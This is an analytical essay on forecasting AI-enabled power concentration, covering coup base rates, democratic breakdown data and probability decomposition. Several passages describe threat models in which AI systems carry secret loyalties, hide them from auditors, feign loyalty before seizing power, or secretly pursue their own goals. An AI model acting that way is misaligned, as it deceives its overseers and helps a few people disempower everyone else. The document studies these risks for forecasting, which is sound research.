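# Estimating the probability and impact of AI-enabled power concentration

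## What exactly is being estimated?

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group of people gains enough power through AI to disempower most other people. It can happen suddenly through a coup, or legally over many years as the people who own or control the most capable systems become an oligarchy. Humans end up in charge in both cases, unlike when AI systems take power for themselves, which is covered by a separate literature.

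AI-enabled power concentration of the kind considered here has not happened yet, so nobody can estimate its probability from the frequency of past cases. Analysts have to rely on the history of ordinary coups, chains of argument, economic models or expert judgement. Each method needs a clearly defined event, and the field has not settled on one. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, has published a long profile of the problem, *Extreme power concentration*. The post announcing it, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, concedes that researchers do not yet share a way of thinking about the subject.

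### Why AI might concentrate power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A dictator who wants to clear a square needs soldiers willing to do it, officials to sign the orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse, stall or change sides. This dependence spreads some power through a society, whatever its constitution. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that AI could remove this dependence, because a leader whose machines can fight, administer and produce no longer has to persuade anybody. The report is about systems well beyond those of 2025, which beat top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and can run robots in place of soldiers and manual workers.

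The same reasoning applies to other large undertakings. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and Amazon needs 1.5 million people to run. Someone with an AI workforce could attempt projects of that size without convincing employees that the plan is acceptable. Governments today also have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because citizens' taxes fund the state. That reason would weaken if a handful of AI companies funded it instead. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by natural resources to be less accountable to their people.

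Forethought names three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce with a single, open loyalty to an institution's leader, which can arise without anyone planning a coup in advance. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a stand-off with a rival power, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. The second is secret loyalty, where a system appears to serve its institution but works for someone else. A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build this loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until systems with the hidden loyalty reached the armed forces. Forethought accepts that doing this to a prominent system without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, but expects the automation of AI research to make it easier. The third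 is exclusive access, where a few people hold capabilities that nobody else can match, either because only one or two projects can afford to develop frontier models or because only the most senior people inside a project may use its best models. Each factor can strengthen the others. For example, exclusive access to strong hacking and research tools would help an executive hide a secret loyalty from auditors.

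These conditions could serve different people, and three routes come up again and again.

A head of government already commands the army and the civil service, and could fill both with loyal systems. Taking over the state from the top is an executive coup, or self-coup; Tom Davidson, one of the people behind the Forethought report, treats the two terms as the same in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview. (Generals could attempt a more traditional coup with the same tools.)

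The leaders of an AI company start without an army, so they would need secret loyalties within an existing one, the ability to hack it, or factories that could produce weapons faster than a government could react.

On the last route, power becomes concentrated without anyone seizing it, as income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, a few firms become too important to regulate, and the public loses the ability to follow what is going on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that firms or countries with a temporary lead could make it permanent by buying up scarce minerals and energy sites or filing patents on an unprecedented scale.

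The routes overlap. A very rich company can help a president into office, and a president can hand one company a monopoly. Anyone who estimates the three separately and adds them up will count the mixed cases more than once.

80,000 Hours also lists several forces that work against power concentration: competition may keep good models spread among many actors, a leader's burst of progress may peter out and let others catch up, and AI may make governments more transparent or direct democracy more practical. People who hold power today will also fight to keep it. Much of any estimate is a guess about how strong these forces are.

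### A definition in three parts

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, is the most careful attempt to define the extreme version of the event. It borrows from the sociologist Max Weber and treats power as the ability to secure the outcomes one wants, including against resistance. Extreme concentration has three components, all of which must be present.

1. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. The advantage may come from better models, from control of hardware, or from joining AI to something the actor already has, such as a security service.
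2. The actor uses that power to "severely disempower a majority of people". This can be political (a coup, repression), economic (the loss of labour income, dependence on one supplier), coercive or military, or a matter of what people are able to know and believe.
3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that people cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it. A ruler might no longer need a coalition that could turn on him. Strikes lose their force once nobody needs the strikers. Values built into AI systems could outlive the leader who chose them.

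Each component excludes some cases. A company with a huge technical lead that sells to everyone on fair terms has acquired power without disempowering anyone, so it fails the second condition. A president who uses AI surveillance to crush the opposition but loses power four years later meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the concentration of power didn't last.

The word "majority" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to one country or to the world. Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme risk as a global one. A coup in Washington would disempower Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. It would disempower everyone else only if the new rulers could turn an American lead in AI into dominance abroad. Forethought thinks this is possible if AI development is fast enough, but it is a further step with its own probability. 80,000 Hours uses a similarly demanding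 definition, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. No institution, including the US government, has that much power today, so capturing one government would be at most a step towards meeting this definition. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, also has in mind de facto control over global political and economic decisions.

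Stead and Hobbs intended their definition for sorting scenarios and choosing where to intervene, and it works well for that. But it has no thresholds for "small group", "severely" or "meaningfully", so a forecaster has to supply them.

### Probability, horizon and risk

A probability in this field is a degree of belief. Someone who puts 10% on a coup is as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The figure is not the share of comparable countries that had coups, since there are no comparable countries with AI of this kind. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* and write that the resulting percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

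Every such figure has a horizon, the period it covers. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI could help overthrow governments with Tom Davidson*, another podcast interview, rightly treats Davidson's risk estimates for the next 5 years and the next 30 separately. A 10% chance in each five-year period would compound to about 88% over a century, so a 10% estimate with no stated horizon could describe a moderate danger or a very likely outcome.

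Many figures are also conditional, meaning they give the chance of one thing assuming another holds. An analyst may estimate how likely a coup is if AI surpasses human experts, without saying how likely that is. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for two sets of answers. One assumed "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. The other assumed that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The researchers deliberately kept the second description brief, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. If so, the answers are hard to compare, just as they would be if the event were vaguely defined.

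Conditional probabilities show how much hangs on the definition. Write A for the acquisition of power, D for the disempowerment of the majority and E for entrenchment. Then:

P(A and D and E) = P(A) × P(D, given A) × P(E, given A and D)

As a made-up example, suppose someone puts 30% on acquisition within 30 years, 50% on disempowerment if that happens, and 20% on entrenchment if both happen. The chance of the first two is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%, and the chance of all three is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 3%. This person could give "the probability of AI-enabled power concentration" as 30%, 15% or 3%, depending on whether they count it as beginning at acquisition, disempowerment or entrenchment. Two people who agree on all three estimates could therefore still give different answers.

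Risk combines probability and impact. Saeri and colleagues follow the usual rule in risk management, taken from the ISO 31000 standard, and rank dangers by their likelihood-weighted impact, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives counts the same as a 10% chance of losing 100. The definition of the event affects both probability and impact. A broadly defined event is more likely than a narrowly defined one but less harmful on average, because it includes milder cases. Multiplying the 30% from the example by the harm of a permanent global dictatorship would therefore give a result ten times too high. This mistake is easy to make when the probability comes from one author and the description of the harm from another.

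### What it takes to fix the event

Operationalising an event means defining it precisely enough that observers could later agree on whether it happened. The kinds of power concentration that analysts worry about most are hard to define this way.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state centralises AI development on grounds of national security and gains sole access to a vast AI workforce. His party wins landslides with perfectly tuned messages. He prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers, and dissolves the legislature with hardly any opposition. Most people would say a coup has taken place by the end, but they could disagree about when it happened. If the forecast's deadline falls between the emergency powers and the dissolution, whether the coup counts depends on wording that someone has to choose beforehand.

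80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which power becomes concentrated without a coup. By 2035, the executives of two fictional AI companies steer a government council through the models that draft its proposals, evaluate its options and filter its information. They could seize control openly but don't need to, so a forecaster who counts only coups would miss this case.

The definition also needs a rule for how much AI must contribute to a power grab for it to count as AI-enabled. Plotters in the 2030s will presumably use AI for something, as they now use telephones. A useful definition would depend on whether the attempt could have succeeded without AI, but nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. Forethought also raises a mixed case, in which a leader takes power using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal and later seize power for themselves. This could count as a human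 takeover, an AI takeover, or one followed by the other.

The four events below have probabilities attached to them already or could have.

| Event | Who could judge that it had happened | Is it a matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|
| A coup in the United States | Scholars who keep records of coups, along with courts and the press; they would agree more readily on a seizure by force than on a president's step-by-step takeover | Hardly, for a seizure by force; an executive coup builds up by degrees |
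| A few firms hold a set share of economic power | Statisticians, once someone has fixed the measure, the number of firms and the share | Yes, until a threshold turns it into a yes-or-no question |
| "Authoritarian lock-in" | Nobody with certainty at the time; historians could rule it out if the regime fell | The word suggests all or nothing, but durability comes in degrees |
| Unequal distribution of AI's benefits | Statisticians can measure inequality; whether it is unfair is a moral judgement | Entirely |

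The American coup is the easiest of these to forecast, and Davidson's estimate of about 10% concerns an event of this sort. The forecaster must still specify whether a failed attempt counts and how long the plotters have to hold power. The event is relatively clear, but it excludes gradual oligarchy and includes coups that collapse within a month.

For firms, the probability can depend heavily on the measure chosen. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP, so a forecast that one will earn 10% describes a company more than ten times larger than any that exists. But Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If the event is "three firms control most AI compute", it has already happened and its probability is 1. Both measures are legitimate, but they don't quite capture power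 in Weber's sense. A government may be able to tax or break up a very large company, but might not be able to do either to a much smaller one that supplies the army's only working AI.

Lock-in, by contrast, is close to what people fear most, but no observer can confirm it. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* sets out the full scale behind the expert survey, which puts "authoritarian takeover" at level 4, severe, and "authoritarian lock-in" at level 5, catastrophic. If a takeover occurred in 2029, an observer at the end of 2030 could not tell which of the two it was, because the difference lies in the decades that follow. The regime's later collapse would show that it was not lock-in, but its survival would leave the question open.

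A forecaster can get around this by using a proxy that observers could check, such as whether a regime survives for a fixed number of years or whether it has the means to stay in power. Those means might include an automated army that obeys one person, or the arrangement described in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, in which a regime keeps a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and restocks its AI workforce with fresh copies. A regime with all of these means might still fall because its leaders quarrel, so a forecaster who uses the second proxy should say how likely that seems.

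The benefits of AI are already unequally distributed, and the only open question is how unequal they will become. A curve giving the chance that inequality passes each of several levels by a set date therefore makes more sense than a single probability. In the survey, experts estimated harm in a similar way. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the harm might get over five years.

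Its category for this subject, however, combines two of the events in the table under one heading, "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". One expert may have pictured a dictatorship and another a small increase in the number of billionaires. The severity levels cover ten kinds of harm, from deaths to privacy, and experts were instructed to go by whichever kind was worst. A financial loss of $100 billion therefore reaches the catastrophic level even if no one seizes power. Saeri and colleagues say that the entries at a given level may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths listed at the same level. The panel's probability of catastrophic harm from power centralisation therefore covers more than a permanent dictatorship, which the experts were not asked about separately.

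## What can past coups and democratic breakdowns tell us?

The most direct way to forecast a rare event is to count how often it has happened before. Dividing the number of events by the number of opportunities gives a base rate. Researchers who study coups usually measure opportunities in country-years (one country observed for one year). For example, ten coups in 500 country-years would give a base rate of 2% per country per year.

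To estimate a base rate, an analyst has to choose which country-years to count. No rule settles what belongs in this comparison class. For an American coup in 2035, it could be all countries since 1950, all democracies, rich democracies, or democracies whose leaders are already weakening the courts and the press. A narrower class resembles the United States more closely but may contain hardly any coups, while most cases in a broad class come from countries quite unlike it. Whichever class the analyst picks, the base rate still has to be adjusted for AI.

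### Counting coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compiled a widely used dataset that they still update. They define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. The dataset contains 491 attempts since 1950, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of leader, counts 245 successes between 1950 and 2024. Over roughly 12,000 country-years, each country therefore averaged about a 4% annual rate of attempts and a 2% rate of successes. These totals may soon change, because when Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, they also said they would make substantial revisions in the following weeks.

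The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, uses a broader definition than Powell and Thyne and lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. That is nearly twice as many successes as Powell and Thyne count, and the few extra years can explain little of the gap. The success rate is 54% excluding conspiracies and 41% including them.

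Powell and Thyne's definition also excludes much of what worries people about AI. It doesn't cover a president who dissolves the legislature, because he is not unseating the sitting executive, or the leaders of a private AI company, because they are not part of the state. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, with high-ranking officers the largest group, and that civilians led only a few. The record is therefore more informative about generals than about the presidents and chief executives in many AI scenarios.

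A forecast of Turkey's coup risk would depend heavily on whether the comparison class was Western Asia or Eastern Europe. Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*, published after the failed Turkish coup of July 2016, counts six attempts in Turkey's history. Its neighbours in Western Asia had seen 45 attempts since 1950, but Eastern Europe had seen only two, one of which was the Ukrainian revolution of 2014, which many people would not call a coup.

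### When democracies break down

A second approach is to follow democracies over time and record when they stop being democratic, whoever ends them. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) covered 135 countries between about 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that earned at least half their income from oil. It recorded 39 breakdowns in 1,611 years of democracy, or 2.4% a year. The rate fell steeply as countries grew richer. The incomes in the table are per person, in 1985 dollars adjusted for differences in price levels.

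| Democracies in the class | Breakdowns | Country-years | Rate per year | Chance over 30 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to $1,000 | 9 | 72 | 12.5% | 98% |
| All incomes | 39 | 1,611 | 2.4% | 52% |
| Above $4,000 | 4 | 960 | 0.42% | 12% |
| Above $6,000 | 1 | 740 | 0.14% | 4% |
| Above $7,000 | 0 | 619 | 0% | 0% |

The United States had the highest income in the sample, $18,095 in 1989, so it belongs to every class in the table except the first. Its 30-year risk is 52%, 12%, 4% or 0%, depending on the class used.

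More recent figures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that scores countries with the help of thousands of experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, and finds 44 countries moving substantially towards autocracy. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those democracies (54%) have already broken down.

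That 54% covers only the countries on the list at one point in time, so it is not the chance that a declining democracy eventually fails. Countries leave the list when their decline ends. South Korea left after surviving President Yoon Suk Yeol's failed attempt at martial law in 2024, but Russia and Turkey left because their autocracies had become stable. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies joined the list only recently, so their declines have had little time to progress.

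The United States is now on this list too. Nord and colleagues report that it has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, although its elections have held up so far. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy since 2000. Five of those falls followed military coups, and the other followed a self-coup in Tunisia.

So a forecast for the United States could start from zero breakdowns in 619 years or from 15 breakdowns in 28 countries. The second reference class uses newer information about the United States. But the breakdowns V-Dem describes happened in poorer countries with a shorter history of democracy, such as Georgia, Mexico and Serbia. I don't expect anyone to settle on a single class, and a forecaster who reports only one hides most of the uncertainty.

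Statistical models can use many characteristics at once. *Varieties of Forecasts* (Morgan, Beger and Glynn, 2019) set out to predict "adverse regime transitions", meaning any year-to-year move down V-Dem's scale from liberal democracy to electoral democracy, electoral autocracy and closed autocracy. These transitions include the collapse of democracies, but also the United States' loss of liberal democracy status and an autocracy's abolition of multiparty elections. The base rate is roughly 4% over two years, though the yearly rate has ranged from 1.4% to 10%.

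The current version of the V-Dem Institute's *V-Forecast* averages three machine-learning models, which draw on over 400 variables and more than 7,000 country-years. In tests on 2010 to 2019, given one country that suffered a transition and one that did not, it would assign the first a higher risk 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for deciding which countries to watch, but the latest forecasts on the project's page cover only 2022 and 2023.

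Longer forecasts are harder. Cincotta (2021), in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, reviewed forecasts he and a colleague had made for 2010 to 2020 using a simple model and population projections. He judged them surprisingly good overall, but they predicted too much liberalisation in a decade when democracy was mostly in retreat. Forecasts about advanced AI usually have to cover at least as long a period.

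### Estimating a rate from zero events

The zero in the table's last row is not a sensible forecast, because 619 years without a breakdown do not make one impossible. In the best-known version of the finding, no democracy in the study fell at an income higher than Argentina's in 1975, shortly before a junta overthrew President Isabel Perón.

People usually quote this finding with a figure of 736 country-years. Przeworski and Limongi's table groups countries into income bands, but its totals are consistent with that figure. The only breakdown in the 740 country-years above $6,000 was Argentina's, and no democracy fell in the 619 above $7,000, so the number of country-years above Argentina's income level must be between 619 and 739.

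One method for dealing with zero events is the rule of three, which gives an upper limit. Call the yearly chance of a breakdown p. If every year is an independent trial with the same chance, the probability of 736 years without a breakdown is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 736 times. The limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^736 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 736 = 0.41% a year

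The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 0.41% a year, we would see a record with no cases less than 5% of the time. Over 30 years, 0.41% a year compounds to 11.5%, which is an upper bound, though people sometimes misquote it as an estimate.

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where s is the number of events in n past trials. With no events in 736 years, that is 1/738, or 0.14% a year, which compounds to about 4% over 30 years. The rule assumes that, before looking at any data, every rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. That assumption strongly affects the estimate when there are no events to outweigh it. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, in effect adds half an event instead of a whole one, which lowers the 30-year figure to 2%.

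Both rules also treat the 736 years as independent, but they came from the same rich countries year after year, during a Cold War in which many of those countries belonged to one alliance. Nobody knows how much to discount the record for this. If it contains only as much information as 184 independent years, a quarter of the total, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.6% a year, or 39% over 30 years.

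In *Why Turkey's authoritarian descent shakes up democratic theory* (Good Authority, 2016), the political scientist Jason Brownlee put Argentina's 1975 income per person at $8,043 in 2005 prices and Turkey's in 2010 at more than a quarter higher. It was unclear at the time whether Turkey was still a democracy. One scholar dated its breakdown to 2014, while Freedom House, which rates political freedom, still considered it an electoral democracy in 2015. Brownlee argued that if Turkey had become autocratic, the breakdown rate for democracies richer than Argentina was in 1975 could no longer be zero.

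Nord and colleagues now classify Turkey, Hungary (from 2018) and Mexico (from 2024) as electoral autocracies, though with some doubt about whether Mexico still counts as a democracy. The classification of Hungary predates its April 2026 election. All three countries were richer than Argentina had been in 1975, so they disprove the claim that such democracies never fall, at least on V-Dem's definition. But rich democracies have also survived many more years since 1990, which limits how much these cases raise the estimated rate. If the total is now 2,000 country-years, which is only a guess, Laplace's rule with three breakdowns gives 4/2002, or 0.2% a year. The 30-year figure rises from 4% to about 6%.

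In Turkey, Hungary and Mexico, elected governments weakened democracy over several years. These cases fit Przeworski's later view, described in The Common Reader's *How Democracies End*, that a rich democracy is very unlikely to collapse suddenly, as Weimar Germany did, but that gradual erosion is a real possibility. The Argentine threshold is therefore better evidence about a seizure by force than about an executive coup carried out in stages.

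It is also unclear whether income protects democracy and, if it does, why. *Income and the eventual rise of democracy* (Debowicz et al., 2025) describes the debate as unsettled. *Democracy, Development and the International System*, which studies countries since the early nineteenth century, warns against applying postwar results mechanically to other periods. If rich democracies survive because their governments depend on educated workers who pay taxes and can strike, AI could make a country much richer while removing that protection, and income would then be a poor guide to the risk of democratic breakdown.

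### How long autocracies last

Power concentration in the extreme sense also has to last, and past dictatorships provide some evidence on how likely that is. Przeworski and Limongi recorded 49 transitions to democracy in 2,380 years of dictatorship, or 2.06% a year. If that rate stayed constant, about 54% of dictatorships would survive for 30 years and 12% for a century. Among dictatorships with incomes above $5,000, the rate was 5.7%, which would leave 17% after 30 years, but this estimate is based on just eight transitions.

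These figures are about systems of government, and individual rulers are replaced much faster. Przeworski and Limongi treat a series of dictatorships as one continuous spell, so they count Iran under the shah and then the ayatollahs as a single spell. This is the right choice for studying entrenchment, because people who exchange one dictator for another have not regained any power. Democratisation also often fails to last. Re: Russia, summarising work by V-Dem's founding director Staffan Lindberg, reports that 110 countries began to democratise between 1970 and 2024, but only 60 of them were democracies at the end of that period.

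Past dictatorships have ended after lost wars, economic crises, foreign pressure or the death of a founder such as Franco. An AI workforce would not remove all of these causes, since a regime that controlled one country could still lose a war. But Przeworski and Limongi describe an older theory in which dictatorships weaken because a modern economy cannot run on orders alone and needs its employees' active cooperation. Their data give this theory limited support, since dictatorships became more stable again above an income of about $6,000 per person. To the extent that the theory is true, AI workers who follow orders would make dictatorships last longer than the historical rate suggests.

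### Adjusting the rate for AI

The case for a higher rate starts with why coups fail. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a military coup as a coordination problem. Officers want to end up on the winning side, so they join a coup only if they expect most others to do the same, and their expectations are self-fulfilling. This is why plotters hurry to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won. A leader whose soldiers were obedient machines would have far fewer people to convince. Davidson, speaking to 80,000 Hours, accepts that most of the more than 200 successful coups in the second half of the twentieth century took place outside mature democracies, but he thinks AI could change this by creating new vulnerabilities in the armed forces.

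About half of all coup attempts already succeed, so AI could at most double the number of successful coups if the number of attempts stayed the same. Any larger increase would require more attempts. Attempts could rise a lot in rich democracies, where would-be plotters have presumably held back because they expected to fail. The 50% success rate comes from places where somebody thought a coup was worth trying, so it is little help in estimating how many people elsewhere would try if their prospects improved.

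Those who would leave the rate alone point out that institutions adapt and that defenders get AI too. Plotters have gained new tools before, from television to mobile phones, yet the number of successful coups has fallen over time, according to Wikipedia's *Coup d'état*. Governments could use AI to uncover conspiracies, and could require several people to authorise any major action by a military system. The case for raising the rate also depends on machines that can do the work of soldiers and officials, so it is weaker for the years before those machines exist. I find these arguments persuasive for plots by outsiders or junior officers, but much weaker for executive coups, because the head of government would normally control the defenders' AI.

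There is no historical rate to adjust for a company that builds its own means of force, because no dataset records how many groups have tried to seize power this way. Davidson's analogies are the British Empire, which drew on the wealth and weapons of the Industrial Revolution, and the English longbowmen at Agincourt. In both cases a new technology helped one country's forces defeat another's. He acknowledges that a group developing such technology quickly and using it to overthrow its own government would be new.

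The size of the adjustment therefore has to come from an argument about AI, but a base rate can show how strong that argument must be for a given forecast. Someone who puts 10% on the breakdown of a particular rich democracy within 30 years is assuming a rate of about 0.35% a year. That is 2.6 times the Laplace estimate from the 736 years but below the rule-of-three ceiling, so it is consistent with the historical record. A forecast of 25% implies almost 1% a year, more than twice the ceiling. To defend it, the forecaster needs a strong reason to think that AI changes the odds, or that the 736 years are a poor guide even without AI.

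This check does not work for the global version of the event, because there is only one world to observe and the event has never happened in it. Laplace's rule gives a 32% chance over the next 30 years when applied to the 75 years from 1950 to 2024, but 0.6% when applied to 5,000 years of recorded history. The choice of starting date alone accounts for the fifty-fold difference.

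## How is a probability built from a chain of steps?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened through decomposition, which means dividing the event into steps, putting a probability on each step and multiplying the results. The multiplication works only if forecasters estimate each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened, as with acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. For an AI-enabled coup, the steps are usually, in order, who controls the technology, whether anyone tries to seize power with it, and whether the attempt works.

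### Davidson's 10%

In an August 2025 AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Tom Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said that if he had to pick a number he would say 10%, "but it's very made up", and that he put roughly the same probability on AI systems taking over. He listed the steps afterwards, when Filan asked him to explain the figure, so they are reasons for a number he had already chosen.

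Davidson started with conditions he considers fairly likely. One is that a very small number of companies will develop superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Another is that the government could gain a lot of control over these systems if it tried, through its monopoly on force and its national security agencies. If it doesn't try, control stays with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also expects those executives to want somewhat more power than they have. His example is Elon Musk, who he says altered the chatbot Grok's prompts to make it promote political views Musk likes.

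Davidson was less confident about the two steps that would have to follow. First, someone senior would need to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into a model. That person might be unwilling to go that far, or might find that others had already put checks in place. Second, the plan would have to work, which means getting the hidden loyalty into military systems and being confident that the AI was not secretly pursuing goals of its own. He suggested 40% for each step, which he took to leave him at about 10%. He then wondered whether the answer should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the head of government, and perhaps the probabilities of the two routes should be added.

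He gave no time frame for any of this, and nothing in the exchange links the 10% to the 5-year or 30-year periods used in another of his interviews.

Two steps at 40% multiply to 16%, so the conditions he called likely must have a joint probability of about 62% to bring the total down to 10%. Each condition can still be likely on its own, because there are several of them. Four conditions that each have an 89% chance, given that the earlier ones are met, are all met only 63% of the time.

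Davidson thinks that fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, face a very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have in effect already completed at least half the steps. He accepts that in China the result might be less a coup than an entrenchment of the existing system.

### An illustrative model

Davidson's reasoning can serve as the basis for a simple model with three steps:

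0.65 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.104

The 0.65 is the chance that a very small group controls the most capable AI. The first 0.4 is the chance that someone in that position attempts a coup, and the second is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Both values of 0.4 come from Davidson, but the 0.65 is invented to bring the product close to his answer of 10%, so the model is not independent evidence for that figure. The model is useful for seeing how the result changes under different assumptions about routes and steps.

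Suppose the company route and the presidential route each have a 10.4% probability of producing a successful coup. If they are independent, the chance that neither does is 0.896 × 0.896, or 80.3%, which leaves a 19.7% chance of at least one. If they overlap completely, so that one succeeds whenever the other does, the total stays at 10.4%. Adding the two probabilities, as Davidson suggested, gives 20.8%, which is right only if both routes can never succeed together. The total must lie between 10.4% and 20.8%, however the routes are related.

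Davidson's own account points towards the lower end. He describes a government that either takes control of the AI or leaves it with the companies, and the 0.65 already covers both possibilities. Splitting it into, say, 0.35 for the government and 0.30 for the companies gives:

(0.35 × 0.4 × 0.4) + (0.30 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.104

A forecaster who gave each route its own full 0.65 would count control of the AI twice. But two actors could have control at the same time. A president could have an army of loyal robots while a company kept its best models to itself, and either might then try to seize power. The more likely this is, the further the total would be above 10.4%.

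The same two values of 0.4 also probably don't suit both routes. A president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason at each stage, for example by arguing that military robots should obey their commander-in-chief as soldiers do. A company's leaders have exclusive access to their AI from the start, but they must hide its loyalty to them even from tests that nobody has invented yet. Davidson imagines someone exposing the whole plot by applying a new test to a stored copy of a model five years after its release. The company's general-purpose model probably wouldn't control weapons directly, so it would have to build its loyalty into hundreds of specialised military systems while contractors and security staff looked for flaws. Davidson sees arguments both ways about which route is more likely, and a careful estimate would use separate numbers for each.

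The number of routes depends on how the analyst divides them. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, Davidson separated three threats: a coup through the existing military, a force that the plotters build for themselves, and the gradual removal of checks by an elected leader. Three independent routes at 10.4% each would give a combined probability of 28.1%. But Davidson's list sorts coups by method, while the company and presidential routes sort them by who carries them out. A company that subverts the army appears on both lists, so combining them would count it twice.

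### When the steps depend on each other

The model multiplies 0.4 by 0.4, which assumes that the chance of success is the same whether or not anyone is likely to try. This strong assumption affects the result, as a small example shows.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of future. In the permissive kind, safeguards are weak, and attempt and success each have a probability of 0.7. In the protected kind, each has a probability of 0.1. Both steps still average 0.4, but the average of their product is:

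(0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.25

If the two probabilities varied independently, their product would average 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. After multiplying by 0.65, the chance of a coup is 10.4% if they vary independently and 16.3% if they rise and fall together, although the average for every step is the same in both cases.

The multiplication rule holds when the last step is the chance of success given an attempt. An attempt makes it more likely that the future is a permissive one. Seven in eight of the futures in which someone tries are permissive, so the chance of success given an attempt is 0.625, and the chance that someone tries and succeeds is 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. A forecaster who uses 0.4 for the last step has taken the average chance of success across all futures, including those in which no one tries.

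There are good reasons to expect the probability that someone attempts an AI-enabled coup to be correlated with the probability that the attempt succeeds. People are more likely to try when they expect to win. Both steps also depend on how reliably humans can control advanced AI, because better methods of control would make a coup more tempting and more likely to work. Filan suggested that a company able to give its AI a secret loyalty should worry that the AI was deceiving the company as well. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that might deter an executive with a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because a company that had already decided to release the system would have accepted most of that risk. But he agreed that companies worried about losing control of their AI would hesitate to push for its use in the armed forces, and that a president who knew his AI was unreliable would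 be unwise to give it control of an army.

One step can also become less likely as another becomes more likely. A failed power grab in one country might make more people want to copy it but also alarm legislators elsewhere, so that fewer can. Reckless leaders may try when their odds are poor, while careful ones wait. If the probability of an attempt were 0.7 whenever the probability of success was 0.1, and 0.1 whenever it was 0.7, the product would be 0.07 in both cases and the chance of a coup would be 4.6%.

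| Assumption | Chance of a coup |
|---|---|
| One route, attempt and success vary independently | 10.4% |
| One route, attempt and success are high or low together | 16.3% |
| One route, attempt is high when success is low | 4.6% |
| Two routes that overlap completely | 10.4% |
| Two independent routes | 19.7% |
| Two routes that cannot both happen | 20.8% |

Each step has the same average value in every row of the table. When all the steps are needed, positive dependence between them raises the result, because the conditions that favour each step occur in the same futures. Positive dependence between alternative routes lowers the total, because the routes often succeed in the same futures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the similar point that the chance of escaping every bad outcome is not generally the product of the chances of escaping each, since the outcomes may overlap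 or share causes.

The speed of AI progress is one such shared cause. Davidson expects that a very fast jump from human-level to superhuman systems would widen the gap between the leading project and its rivals, which would help whoever controlled that project. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause will get the total wrong, and whether it is too high or too low depends on whether the cause links steps or routes.

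### Earlier estimates of related events

Analysts used conditional probabilities for related events well before the current debate. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, Caplan (2008) estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* reproduces all his figures.

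| What Caplan assumes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew at the time | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

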